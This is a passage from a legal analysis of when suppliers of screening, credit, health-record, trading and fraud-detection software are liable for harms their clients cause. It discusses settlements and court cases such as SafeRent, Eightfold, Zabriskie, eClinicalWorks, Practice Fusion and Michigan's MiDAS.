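SafeRent agreed to pay $2.275 million to settle the case, according to *Louis, et al. v. SafeRent Solutions, et al.* by Cohen Milstein, the plaintiffs' lawyers. The *Final Approval Order* of the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts, dated November 20, 2024, covers voucher holders in Massachusetts who were refused housing because of their SafeRent Score at any property that used SafeRent's screening. The settlement therefore covered applicants to many landlords, most of whom nobody had sued. The order forbids anyone to use the settlement as evidence that SafeRent did wrong.

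For five years, SafeRent must leave its score, and any recommendation to accept or decline based on a screening score, out of reports on voucher holders. A landlord who wants a score must certify that the applicant does not currently hold a publicly funded voucher (Bloomberg Law, *SafeRent’s $2.3 Million Deal in AI Screening Tool Suit Approved*, 2024). Fortune reports that an outside body acceptable to the plaintiffs must validate any new screening score that SafeRent develops and plans to use. The court can enforce the agreement for five years from the date SafeRent confirms that it has made the changes.

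These terms stop the score from being used on the people for whom it was most likely to be wrong, but they do not require SafeRent to change the formula for anyone else. A Black applicant without a voucher could have made much the same argument about credit history, but the settlement classes included only voucher holders. The complaint had also limited its race class to voucher holders, perhaps because the score's error was easiest to show for them. The score was supposed to predict whether rent would be paid, and a public agency was paying most of it.

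### Eightfold: a job-applicant score as a consumer report

On January 20, 2026, two job applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued Eightfold AI in a California state court. Both had technical backgrounds, applied for jobs through Eightfold's platform in 2025 and never got an interview, according to AI Law Wiki's *Kistler v Eightfold AI Inc*. Eightfold uses a proprietary language model to score and rank candidates for employers, according to Fox Rothschild's *When AI Meets the FCRA* (2026). The plaintiffs say that its "Match Score" is a consumer report, according to ZwillGen's *Plaintiffs Allege AI Hiring Tools Violate FCRA* (2026). They accuse Eightfold of compiling their personal data without the required disclosures or consent. They also allege that it labelled applicants with terms such as "team player" or "introvert" before any human had read the application, according to Akin's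 *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026).

Towards Justice's *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* also relies on California's own law on investigative reports and its unfair competition law. Kistler and Bhaumik do not have to prove discrimination or agency, the two difficulties for the Workday plaintiffs, and the federal government's retreat from disparate-impact enforcement does not affect their case. Every applicant whom Eightfold scored without taking the required steps has the same claim, whatever the score, which makes a class action easier to bring. The plaintiffs must, however, show that a hiring tool fits a definition that Congress wrote in 1970.

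The case had moved to federal court in Northern California by April 2026, when Eightfold asked the judge to dismiss it. It argued that it makes software that employers build into their own personnel systems, and that the Act does not cover software that analyses information applicants provide for an employer's internal use (MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026)). In *Zabriskie v. Fannie Mae*, a helpful precedent for Eightfold, the Ninth Circuit held that the supplier of mortgage-underwriting software was not a consumer reporting agency.

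Eightfold's defence is strongest if its software only compares a CV with a job description. The employer already has the CV, and arguably evaluates the applicant itself, using licensed software. But the Act covers companies that assemble *or* evaluate information, so Eightfold cannot avoid it simply by saying that it only analyses. Its defence is much weaker if it adds information from elsewhere. Fox Rothschild notes that hiring platforms can add publicly available data to candidates' profiles, and a company that does this and sends the result to an employer looks much like a screening company reporting to a landlord.

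Winning the case would not necessarily let applicants see their scores. The Act exempts credit scores and other "risk scores or predictors" from the file that an agency must disclose, and Eightfold could argue that a Match Score is a predictor. Applicants would still have the right to see the underlying information and dispute it. This would help someone whose profile lists the wrong employer, but it is less clear how an agency would investigate a complaint from someone who denies being an introvert.

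## Credit models: when the supplier answers as well as the lender

The precedent most helpful to Eightfold, *Zabriskie v. Fannie Mae*, is about mortgages. American lenders bought credit scores and underwriting software (which assesses whether to make a loan) long before employers bought tools that rank CVs, and Congress has prohibited discrimination in lending since 1974. Even so, regulators and rejected borrowers have nearly always pursued the lender rather than the supplier of the model.

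### From the application to the refusal letter

A lender usually starts with the application and a report from a credit bureau. A model turns these into a score, often an estimate of how likely the applicant is to default. The lender compares the score with a cut-off and also uses the score to set the interest rate. It may also have "knockout" rules that reject some people before the model scores them. If the lender refuses the loan, federal law requires it to give specific reasons. These reasons normally come from the inputs that lowered the score most, and the software that calculated the score often selects the reasons.

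A supplier can provide any part of this process, but the lender normally sets the cut-off score, makes the loan contract and has the legal duty to explain a refusal. Regulation B, the federal rule that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, allows a lender to use a scoring system obtained from someone else. According to *Comment for 1002.2*, part of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, the lender must then make sure the system works on the lender's own data. A supplier's proof that the model predicted defaults well at 50 other banks does not satisfy that duty.

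The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination in any aspect of a credit transaction on grounds including race, sex, age and receipt of public assistance. Only a "creditor" can violate the Act and owe damages, and it has no provision on aiding someone else's violation. A supplier's liability under the Act therefore depends on whether it is a creditor itself.

### Three suppliers and the definition of a creditor

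The legal definition of "creditor" is broader than the everyday word. In the U.S. Code, it covers anyone who regularly extends credit or "regularly arranges" for someone else to extend it. The CFPB's Regulation B (*12 CFR Part 1002*) covers a person who "regularly participates in a credit decision, including setting the terms of the credit". It also covers businesses, such as car dealers, that regularly refer applicants to lenders, but only for the rules against discrimination and against discouraging people from applying.

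A company that sells the same score to thousands of lenders is probably not a creditor. It does not know what cut-off a particular bank uses or what else the bank considers, and it sets no loan terms. The regulation also treats the creditor and the "other person" who supplied a scoring system as separate parties, which would make little sense if supplying the system made someone a creditor.

A company that builds a custom model for one lender is harder to classify. If the lender's staff choose the cut-offs and run the model, the company resembles the seller of a generic score. But if the company runs the model on its own servers, recommends the cut-off, adjusts it every month and returns "approve" or "decline", which the lender's system carries out automatically, it regularly participates in the lender's decisions. A plaintiff could then plausibly argue that it is a creditor. Courts have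 given little guidance on where the line falls.

A platform that finds borrowers, scores them and sets their interest rates for a partner bank fits the definition best. The platform arranges the credit and participates in the decision, though the bank may be the lender on paper. Even if a court found that the bank alone made the credit decision, the platform would still refer applicants and could not discriminate in doing so.

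The definition also provides a defence, under which a person is not a creditor for another creditor's violation unless the person knew of the practice, or had reasonable notice of it, before becoming involved in the transaction. This protects a platform whose partner bank secretly rejects applicants from certain neighbourhoods. It helps much less if the platform's own model discriminates, because the platform would then have committed the violation itself.

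### Zabriskie v. Fannie Mae

The Fair Credit Reporting Act offers another way to hold the supplier liable if it assembles or evaluates information about people in order to furnish reports on them. The leading appellate decision on underwriting software is the Ninth Circuit's *Zabriskie v. Federal National Mortgage Association* (2019).

In 2008 Richard and Kristin Zabriskie sold their home in a short sale, meaning their lender agreed to accept a sale price lower than what they owed. More than two years later they tried to refinance the mortgage on their next house. Several lenders ran the application through Desktop Underwriter, a program licensed from Fannie Mae, a government-sponsored company that buys mortgages from lenders. Lenders use the program to check whether a proposed loan qualifies for purchase. Under Fannie Mae's rules, a short sale disqualified a borrower for two years and a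 foreclosure for seven.

Three of the eight reports on the couple falsely listed a foreclosure. The credit bureaus had no payment code for a short sale, and some of their records used code 9. Fannie Mae had programmed the software to treat code 9 as a foreclosure, although it knew the bureaus used the codes inconsistently. Two lenders refused the loan, and the couple could not refinance between May 2012 and August 2013.

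The judge ruled before trial that Fannie Mae was a consumer reporting agency. A jury awarded the Zabriskies $30,000, and the judge added about $721,000 in legal fees and costs. The Ninth Circuit reversed 2–1, which cancelled both awards.

In January 2019 Judge Clifford Wallace wrote for the Ninth Circuit majority that Fannie Mae had not assembled or evaluated anything, because the lenders did that when they used its software. He reasoned that the person who uses a tool performs the act, and the tool's maker does not. That reasoning would have protected almost every supplier of credit software, but the court removed it in an amended opinion that October. The court instead assumed, without deciding, that Fannie Mae did assemble or evaluate information, and held only that it did not do so to furnish reports to others, because its purpose was to tell lenders which loans it would buy.

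The amended decision is much less useful to an ordinary supplier, because a company that sells scores and never buys loans cannot argue that its reports only describe its own purchasing plans. Eightfold cannot argue this either, so *Zabriskie* helps it less than the outcome suggests. Before the amendment, a federal court in Northern California followed the January opinion and granted Fannie Mae summary judgment in another borrower's case, according to Orrick's *District Court cites 9th Circuit, holds Fannie Mae is not a CRA* (2019).

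Judge Robert Lasnik dissented. He pointed out that the software had reported a foreclosure that appeared in none of the data it received. The majority replied that the message only reflected a bureau's code. Lasnik also thought Fannie Mae provided a service rather than simply selling a tool. The software ran on Fannie Mae's network, the credit bureaus paid Fannie Mae a dollar for each report, and its contract called it the lender's agent for obtaining credit data. He compared Fannie Mae to a company that measures a gap with its own laser and sends the customer the figure.

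His best argument concerned one of the software's three possible answers, "Approve/Ineligible", which meant that the loan's risk was acceptable but Fannie Mae could not buy it. If Fannie Mae had wanted only to say whether it would buy the loan, "eligible" and "ineligible" would have been enough. The majority did not answer this point. Two years earlier, another Ninth Circuit panel had allowed a similar complaint to proceed, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Ninth Circuit Reverses Dismissal of Plaintiffs' FCRA Complaint Against Fannie Mae* (2017). That decision was unpublished and did not bind the *Zabriskie* judges.

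Fannie Mae's role as a buyer of loans, which protected it from the Zabriskies' claim, could count against it under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Under the CFPB's commentary, a creditor may include a potential purchaser of a loan who influences the lender's decision by indicating whether it will buy. The Zabriskies, however, complained of an error, not discrimination.

### Service providers and substantial assistance

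The Consumer Financial Protection Act of 2010 has two provisions that can apply to suppliers who are neither creditors nor consumer reporting agencies. One bars a "service provider" from unfair, deceptive or abusive practices. The term covers a company that provides a material service to a consumer-finance business in connection with that business's product, including by helping to design, operate or maintain it. It excludes support services that businesses in general buy. A company that builds and updates a bank's loan-approval model probably qualifies, while one that rents the bank its e-mail system does not.

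The other provision applies to any person who "knowingly or recklessly" gives substantial assistance to a finance company's unfair, deceptive or abusive practice. The helper is liable to the same extent as the company. The provision reaches further than service-provider status because the helper needs no particular kind of contract, but the government must prove what the helper knew or recklessly ignored. Only government enforcers, mainly the CFPB and the states, can use either provision.

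In November 2018 the CFPB settled with Conduent Business Services, which supplied software that car lenders used to manage existing loans, not to decide who got one. The bureau found that defects in the software had caused lenders to send credit bureaus wrong information about more than a million borrowers, and that Conduent had known of defects without telling all its clients. It called this an unfair practice. Conduent paid a $1.1 million penalty and had to explain the errors to the lenders. Although Conduent never dealt with the borrowers, the bureau treated its failure to tell all its clients as a violation by Conduent itself. The case ended in a consent order, so no court reviewed that theory.

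Neither provision fits discrimination well. A service provider must also obey the other federal consumer-finance laws, but the ban on credit discrimination applies only to creditors. The CFPB tried to close this gap in 2022 by telling its examiners that discrimination could be an "unfair" practice. A federal court in Texas rejected that reading in 2023. For now, a supplier faces more legal risk if it hides a defect or makes false claims about its model to borrowers than if the model disadvantages a protected group.

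### Earnest: a lender that built its own models

The most detailed public account of what a state considers wrong with a credit model is the Massachusetts Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance* with Earnest, a student-loan company. Earnest agreed in July 2025 to pay $2.5 million to settle the state's allegations, but denied breaking any law.

The state's main complaint about data was that, until September 2017, Earnest used the "cohort default rate", the average rate at which a college's former students default on their loans, in scoring refinancing applicants. The state alleged that this made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than white applicants to lose points. Until June 2023, Earnest also automatically rejected applicants who had neither citizenship nor a green card, without considering whether they could repay.

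The state also alleged that Earnest's underwriters could override its early model without a written policy on exceptions, and sometimes did so to give discounts to applicants with prestigious jobs. It said Earnest designed a later model at least partly to reproduce those decisions, and did not test its models for disparate impact.

Earnest's refusal letters were also inaccurate. Employees chose the reasons from a drop-down menu that at times omitted factors the model counted, such as the applicant's college. They picked another reason when the real one was missing. When the software could not produce a reason, Earnest passed the file to an employee who could not see why the model had refused the loan.

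Earnest must now test its models for discrimination every year, use interpretable models, confirm that each stated reason is accurate, and stop using the cohort default rate and college rankings. It must also keep an inventory of every underwriting model it uses or develops, including the training data and the parameters.

Earnest answered for all of this because it both made the loans and built the model. Massachusetts Attorney General Andrea Campbell said in *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025) that the settlement would put "lenders on notice", and did not mention suppliers. But similar terms could also put pressure on a supplier, because a lender that licensed its model could not keep such an inventory unless the supplier disclosed the training data and parameters, which suppliers usually treat as trade secrets.

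### Upstart: outside monitoring without a lawsuit

Upstart is much closer to a supplier. It runs an online platform whose model assesses and prices personal loans that partner banks make. Besides the usual credit data, the model has used applicants' education and employment. In 2017 the CFPB gave Upstart a "no-action letter" stating that the bureau's staff did not intend to bring a discrimination case over the model. Two years later the bureau published results that Upstart had supplied, indicating that the model approved 27% more applicants than a traditional model, at average interest rates 16% lower.

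Those figures don't show how the model treats different races. It could approve more Black applicants and more white applicants than the older model while the gap between their approval rates stayed the same or grew. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, requested quotes for hypothetical borrowers who were identical except for their college. For a $30,000 loan over five years, a graduate of Howard, a historically Black university, would have paid about $3,500 more than a graduate of New York University. The test showed that the college could change the price, but it could not measure the racial disparity among Upstart's real applicants, who differ in many other ways.

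Later that year, Upstart, the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, agreed to let the law firm Relman Colfax examine the model and publish reports. Nobody had sued, and the agreement did not require Upstart to adopt the firm's recommendations. Testers commonly compare approval rates. If a model approves 30% of Black applicants and 40% of white applicants, the ratio is 0.75. They then assess whether the gap is likely to be due to chance and whether it is large enough to matter in practice. Outside mortgage lending, lenders generally may not ask about race, so testers have to estimate it from names and addresses. Relman Colfax found significant disparities in approvals between Black and white applicants.

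Upstart and its monitor, Relman Colfax, then disagreed about whether Upstart should switch to a less discriminatory alternative, which disparate-impact law may require in lending as in housing. Developers can search for one by training many versions of a model and comparing their accuracy and approval gaps. Relman Colfax found versions with smaller gaps but slightly lower measured accuracy. It thought that a small loss within the margin of error should not rule out an alternative. Upstart objected that even small losses of accuracy matter to a lender, and the dispute was unresolved when the monitoring ended in 2024. Upstart's concern is reasonable, because a small error repeated over many thousands of loans costs money. But if the difference in accuracy between two models is within the margin of error, a lender has a weak basis for insisting that it needs the one with the larger gap.

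### Why suppliers are rarely sued

No court in these cases held a company liable for discrimination as the supplier of a credit model to an independent lender. Conduent's software did not decide on loans, Earnest was the lender, and Upstart agreed to monitoring without a lawsuit. Fannie Mae, which bought loans, won its case.

The narrow definition of a creditor helps explain why borrowers and regulators tend to pursue the lender rather than the company that built the model. The refusal letter is another reason. It must give the lender's reasons and identify a credit bureau whose report the lender used, but it need not name the model's supplier, so a rejected borrower may never learn that the supplier exists. A borrower who does would still lack the lender's records on other applicants, the same problem the Workday plaintiffs face. Regulators have less reason to look for the supplier because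 they already supervise the lender and can make it change or drop the model.

### The federal rules in late 2026

The federal government has also withdrawn from much of this field. In a rule that took effect on July 21, 2026, the CFPB removed disparate impact from Regulation B and asserted that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act never covered it (National Consumer Law Center, *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*). The change matters particularly for credit models, since few developers would use race as an input and most complaints concern unequal effects. In August the Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims (Berry 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*).

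The rule also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants, which now covers only statements, including images. Choosing who sees a loan advertisement is not a statement, so a lender could probably use a model that mostly skips Black neighbourhoods without violating this ban. The general ban on discrimination would still apply if the lender skipped them because of race.

The National Urban League and a Massachusetts group of community developers sued over the rule on October 29, 2026, according to Rouzer (2026), *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. It was the second such suit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. Private plaintiffs can still argue that the Act itself covers disparate impact, a question the Supreme Court has never decided. According to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework,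 Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, it is unclear whether courts will accept the bureau's reading. *Loper Bright*, the decision that Workday used against the EEOC's views, also means judges need not defer to the CFPB. For home loans, plaintiffs can rely on the Fair Housing Act, under which the Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in 2015. A supplier would answer, as CoreLogic did, that its client made the decision to refuse.

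The duty to explain refusals has survived better. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB told lenders that they could not use an algorithm so complex that they were unable to give specific and accurate reasons for a refusal. The bureau withdrew that circular and a 2023 circular on the same duty on May 12, 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. The withdrawal did not change the statute, which still requires specific reasons. A lender whose supplier cannot explain a score still risks a violation, but it no longer has the bureau's guidance to cite when negotiating a contract with the supplier.

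From 2011, bank regulators expected banks to test the models they bought much as they tested their own, and to ask suppliers for evidence that the models worked. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced that policy in April and is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It still discusses suppliers' products, but banks will face no supervisory criticism for failing to follow it, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2026). It also excludes generative AI, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*. It therefore gives no specific guidance on checking a licensed language model that a bank uses for underwriting, although the lending laws still apply to the bank's decisions.

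Some states are moving the other way. New Jersey has adopted a disparate-impact rule, and the Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike it down, arguing that it pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices (Romero (2026), in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). Massachusetts could bring another case like the one against Earnest under its consumer protection law, because it alleged in that case that the company's use of the cohort default rate was an unfair practice as well as a violation of the federal Act.

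## Software whose design produces the client's violation

Companies that supply credit models have rarely faced liability for discrimination, because the lender makes the decision. That defence is weaker when the vendor has built the violation into the product, so that a client breaks the law by using the software as intended and may not know it. Two makers of medical-record software agreed to pay a combined $300 million over products of this kind. However, prosecutors failed to convict a programmer who wrote a trading tool for one customer, and people whom Michigan's software flagged for benefit fraud have struggled to hold the state's contractors liable.

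### A false claim that someone else submits

The False Claims Act, the main federal law against defrauding the government, covers anyone who "knowingly presents, or causes to be presented" a false claim for payment. The words "causes to be presented" mean that a vendor can be liable for false claims its customers submitted, even if the customers believed the claims were true. Customers who had no reason to doubt the claims are not liable, because the Act covers only knowing conduct.

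Under the Act, a company acts "knowingly" if it is aware that information is false, deliberately avoids finding out, or recklessly disregards whether it is true. The government does not have to prove an intent to defraud. The falsehood must also be material, meaning that it could influence the decision to pay. The government can recover three times its loss, plus a penalty for each claim. A private person who learns of a fraud can sue on the government's behalf for a share of the recovery, and the government may take over the case.

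### eClinicalWorks: passing the test without the feature

From 2011 the government paid doctors to adopt electronic health records. Each could receive up to $43,720 over five years through Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, or up to $63,750 over six years through Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes. Doctors had to declare every year that their software was certified and they had met targets for using it. To get the certificate, a vendor declared that its product met the government's criteria and passed a test whose script it could read in advance.

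One certification criterion was that the software could send prescriptions using RxNorm, a standard set of codes for every drug, form and dose. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States' Complaint in Intervention*, eClinicalWorks identified the 16 drugs in the test script and typed their codes into its software instead of connecting it to the full list. The software passed in July 2013 and again in May 2015, when the certifying body retested the feature with the same 16 drugs. The company later told the government that it had not sent the standard codes with prescriptions before August 2016.

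Other alleged faults were more dangerous for patients. The software sometimes displayed several patients' information at once, and its check for harmful drug combinations could fail to run when a doctor customised a drug's strength or form. The department also alleged that the company knew one of its reports miscounted patient visits, a figure that doctors used to claim their payments. When an auditor noticed the error in 2012, an employee wrote in an internal e-mail, "I'm not sure how to justify our numbers on this one."

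The department alleged that doctors "unknowingly submitted tens of thousands of claims" because they relied on the certificate. If the company had told the truth, it could not have gotten the certificate, and its customers would not have qualified for the money. Causation was simpler than in the CoreLogic case because eClinicalWorks's customers made no decision comparable to the landlord's.

In 2017 the company and three of its founders agreed to pay $154.92 million, for which they were jointly liable. A developer paid $50,000 and two project managers $15,000 each, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $155 Million*. About $30 million went to Brendan Delaney, a software technician who had worked for New York City and filed the original suit.

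By November 2016, 39,480 healthcare providers using the software had declared that they qualified for the payments. The settlement equals about $3,900 per provider, less than a tenth of the most that one doctor could collect from Medicare. The government's complaint did not give the total paid to these providers. If all had received the Medicare maximum, the total would have been about $1.7 billion, which the Act would have allowed the government to triple. Many must have received far less, but the company still probably paid much less than the government could have sought at trial. The settlement also covered kickbacks, including up to $500 for each doctor whom an existing customer referred.

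eClinicalWorks denied the allegations in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* with the company. The agreement did not release it from liability for personal injury, so a patient harmed by a wrong prescription could still sue. Under a separate five-year agreement with the health department's inspector general, eClinicalWorks had to hire an outside organisation to assess its quality controls, give customers updated versions free of charge, and let them move their data to a competitor without a penalty.

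No court tested the government's theory, because the Justice Department filed its complaint "for the limited purpose of settlement". The department used the same phrase in its *United States' Complaint in Intervention* against Modernizing Medicine, another health-record vendor, and in a complaint that athenahealth, a third vendor, had caused false claims by paying for referrals. These cases show what vendors will pay to avoid a trial under the Act, but not how far a court would extend the word "causes".

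### Practice Fusion: an alert with a sponsor

Practice Fusion gave doctors its health-record software for free. It made money partly from drug companies, which paid for alerts that appeared on the doctor's screen during a patient's visit. Unlike eClinicalWorks, Practice Fusion admitted the central facts, which appear in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020). It did so as part of an agreement under which prosecutors deferred criminal charges for three years.

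In 2013 Practice Fusion began discussions with a maker of extended-release opioids, highly addictive painkillers that carry a greater risk of overdose than the immediate-release kind. Prosecutors did not name the manufacturer, but Reuters identified it as Purdue Pharma, according to VTDigger, a Vermont news site. The two companies considered an alert that would screen patients for the risk of opioid abuse, but instead built one to increase sales. A Practice Fusion employee estimated that the alert would bring the manufacturer 2,777 more patients and between $8.5 million and $11.3 million in extra revenue. He told colleagues to leave the expected return out of the written proposal and explain it to the client in person.

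The finished alert prompted doctors to record a pain score, question the patient about the pain in more detail, and then choose a follow-up plan from a menu. The menu presented opioids, including extended-release ones, as equal alternatives to physical therapy and non-opioid drugs. A marketing employee at the manufacturer had asked for extended-release opioids to be included. The menu could appear for a patient who had reported pain of only four out of ten twice within four months. Four months before the launch in July 2016, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had advised doctors to prefer other treatments for chronic pain and to keep extended-release opioids for severe, continuous pain. Staff at both companies had read that advice while designing the alert.

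The alert appeared about 230 million times before it ended in spring 2019. In December 2016 Practice Fusion showed the manufacturer data in which extended-release opioids reduced pain less often than any other treatment it had analysed. One of the manufacturer's lawyers considered pausing the program, but it continued.

The $145 million had three parts, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2020):

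- Practice Fusion forfeited $959,700, which was exactly the contract price: $144,600 for a study of past records and $815,100 for work on the alert.
- It paid a criminal fine of about $25.4 million, some 26 times what it had earned from the contract.
- It paid $118.6 million to settle civil claims under the False Claims Act.

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*, the civil payment also resolved allegations about 13 sponsored alerts besides the opioid one. The department also alleged that Practice Fusion, like eClinicalWorks, obtained certification dishonestly, by claiming a data-export feature that several versions of its software lacked. About $5.3 million of the civil payment was for state Medicaid programmes, and the State of Connecticut (2020) put the portion for its own programme at $336,088. The company did not admit the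 civil allegations beyond the conduct covered by the criminal case.

Prosecutors could bring the criminal charges without proving that the alert changed any doctor's decision. The Anti-Kickback Statute makes it a crime to solicit or accept payment for recommending something that a federal health programme may pay for, so the vendor commits the offence by seeking the money. A civil claim must also connect the kickback to a bill, because a kickback makes a bill false only if the bill includes items or services "resulting from" the kickback.

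Practice Fusion admitted that doctors who received the alert prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than those who did not, but it did not admit that the alert was the reason. The deferral agreement required it to concede that the alerts caused "tens of thousands of additional prescriptions" only if it broke the agreement and failed to remedy the breach. The comparison alone cannot prove causation, since doctors who treat more patients in pain would see the alert more often and would also prescribe more painkillers even without it.

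The government later accused Practice Fusion of breaking the agreement, which the company denied. They settled the dispute in March 2022 with a $200,000 fine and an eleven-week extension, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States and Practice Fusion Inc. Resolve Allegations* (2022).

### Thakkar: a program for one trader

A vendor with thousands of customers can say that it does not know what each of them is doing. Jitesh Thakkar, through his company Edge Financial Technologies, wrote a program to order for one customer, which might seem to make his knowledge easier to prove. The customer was Navinder Sarao, a London trader whom the authorities linked to the "flash crash" of 2010, when US share prices briefly collapsed. Sarao used the program for spoofing, which means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them before anyone can accept them. The false orders mislead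 other traders about supply and demand.

Prosecutors charged Thakkar in February 2018 with one count of conspiracy and two of spoofing, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Jitesh Thakkar*. They alleged that he and others had developed and delivered the custom program that Sarao used. Thakkar answered that he had never met Sarao in person and that Sarao had said only that he wanted to keep his orders at the back of the queue, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. Thakkar's side received $24,000 for the work and no share of the millions Sarao made.

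An order at the back of the queue is less likely to trade, which suits a spoofer who wants others to see the order but not accept it. But the order is illegal because the trader intends to cancel it, and prosecutors could not tell from the program's code what Sarao had told Thakkar about that intention, so they needed other evidence. During the 2019 trial, the judge acquitted Thakkar of conspiracy because there was no evidence of an agreement between the two men, according to Perkins Coie's *DOJ Abandons "Secondary" Spoofing Case* (2019).

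The jury still had to decide whether he had aided and abetted the spoofing, which depended on whether he knew what Sarao planned. Perkins Coie reported that ten of the 12 jurors favoured acquittal. The government chose not to try him again. In another spoofing case, against the trader Michael Coscia, prosecutors had not charged the programmer.

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates futures markets, had also sued Thakkar and his company. In August 2020 it agreed to drop its claims against him permanently. The company accepted an order to pay $72,600, about three times the program's fee (Rosen 2020).

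### MiDAS: contractors who automated a state's accusations

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, to detect benefit fraud. Judge David Lawson of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, who heard a lawsuit over the system, called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence" in his *Opinion and Order Denying Motions*. MiDAS followed fixed decision trees. When an employer's records did not match a person's claim, it sent the person a questionnaire. It treated a late or missing reply as proof of intentional fraud, and it did the same with certain multiple-choice answers, even if the person also said the mistake was unintentional.

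MiDAS then billed people for the overpayment plus a penalty of up to four times that amount, and the agency could seize tax refunds and wages. It charged Patti Jo Cahoo $34,475, of which $28,380 was the penalty, because she had not answered a questionnaire that she said she never saw. Michigan's auditor general reviewed 22,000 of the system's fraud findings and found that 93% did not involve fraud, according to Justia's *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019). The agency stopped the automatic fraud decisions in August 2015.

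Cahoo and others sued agency staff and three contractors. FAST Enterprises supplied and configured the software, and CSG Government Solutions advised the agency and managed the project. The third, the analytics company SAS, was no longer a defendant by December 2020. The surviving claim was that the state had taken people's property without due process, meaning fair notice and a chance to be heard.

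The Constitution's guarantee of due process binds governments, not private companies. But a federal statute, 42 U.S.C. § 1983, makes liable anyone who, using the authority of state law, deprives someone of a constitutional right or "causes" the deprivation. A private company can count as acting for the state if it takes part with officials in the state's own work, though a government contract alone is not enough. FAST and CSG argued that they had not acted for the state, but Lawson rejected the argument in December 2020 and again in 2021. In considering whether the plaintiffs could trace their injuries to the companies, he found that both had "worked hand-in-hand" with the agency to develop and manage MiDAS.

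FAST also argued that it could not be liable because MiDAS was not a "person". In the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*, Lawson answered that "MiDAS did not create itself", quoting an earlier appeal in the case.

The companies' better argument was that the agency had set the policies. To decide causation, Lawson asked whether the harm would have happened without the company's work and, if not, whether the agency's later decisions were foreseeable. Foreseeable harm had not been enough to make CoreLogic liable under the Fair Housing Act. In the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Michigan, it can be enough under § 1983, even when someone else makes the final decision.

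The evidence against CSG was mixed. CSG had advised that the system should only recommend decisions for an examiner to review, and that the questionnaire should make clear that it concerned fraud. The agency ignored both suggestions. But CSG had also urged the agency to overcome its staff's reluctance to find fraud, and it had recommended averaging people's earnings when better records were missing. Suppose a woman earned $6,500 in the first six weeks of a quarter and then lost her job. Averaged over 13 weeks, her pay would be $500 a week, so she would appear to have worked while collecting benefits. Lawson called this technique "falsified evidence". CSG had also helped to write the call for bids, which required a system able to decide cases without staff.

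Lawson acknowledged that FAST had a stronger case, because the agency had written the decision trees and FAST had turned them into code. However, FAST had agreed in its contract to develop the notice templates and had assured the state that its product would comply with the law. Witnesses disagreed about whether its staff had also helped write the questionnaires. Lawson left these questions for a jury. He also rejected the defence that FAST had followed the agency's instructions in good faith, because Michigan law already required the agency to appoint representatives to examine claims, and a computer program was not a representative.

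Those rulings let the claims continue but did not make either company liable. Lawson refused to certify a class, which left only a few people's individual claims. In 2023 the Sixth Circuit ended the case against the last two officials, holding that they had qualified immunity, which protects officials who have not violated clearly established law. The court reasoned that the remaining plaintiffs had received notices and a chance to appeal months or years before the state took any money, and it did not decide whether the notices were unlawful. Private contractors cannot claim qualified immunity, and the claims against FAST and CSG were still pending then, according to FindLaw's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc*. But the contractors could use the same facts to argue that these plaintiffs had received due process.

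People who sued the state or its officials got more. In *Zynda v. Arwood*, an earlier federal case against agency officials, the state agreed to review the automated fraud findings and suspend collection. Michigan later banned fraud findings based solely on computer-identified discrepancies. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, a class action in the state courts, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that claimants could seek damages from the state for violations of the state constitution, and the state then agreed to pay $20 million.

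### What the plaintiff had to show in each case

Prosecutors had to prove Thakkar's guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, a stricter standard than the one that applied to the civil claims.

| Case and result | Vendor's knowledge | Design choice | Causation |
|---|---|---|---|
| eClinicalWorks: settled, with liability denied | It knew that its declarations were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were true | It programmed only the 16 codes in the test | Doctors relied on the certificate when they claimed payments |
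| Practice Fusion: charges deferred on admitted facts, civil claims settled | It knowingly and wilfully sought payment for recommending drugs | It let sponsors shape alerts to increase sales | None for the crime; for the civil claims, bills that resulted from the kickbacks |
| Thakkar: acquitted of conspiracy, no verdict on the other counts | He knew that Sarao would use the program for spoofing | The queue feature was relevant but not enough by itself | The program helped Sarao to spoof |
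| FAST and CSG: claims survived summary judgment | No proof that they knew the process was unlawful | They helped to build a process that gave people inadequate notice | The harm depended on their work, and the agency's decisions were foreseeable |

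## General-purpose tools: what the supplier must know or intend

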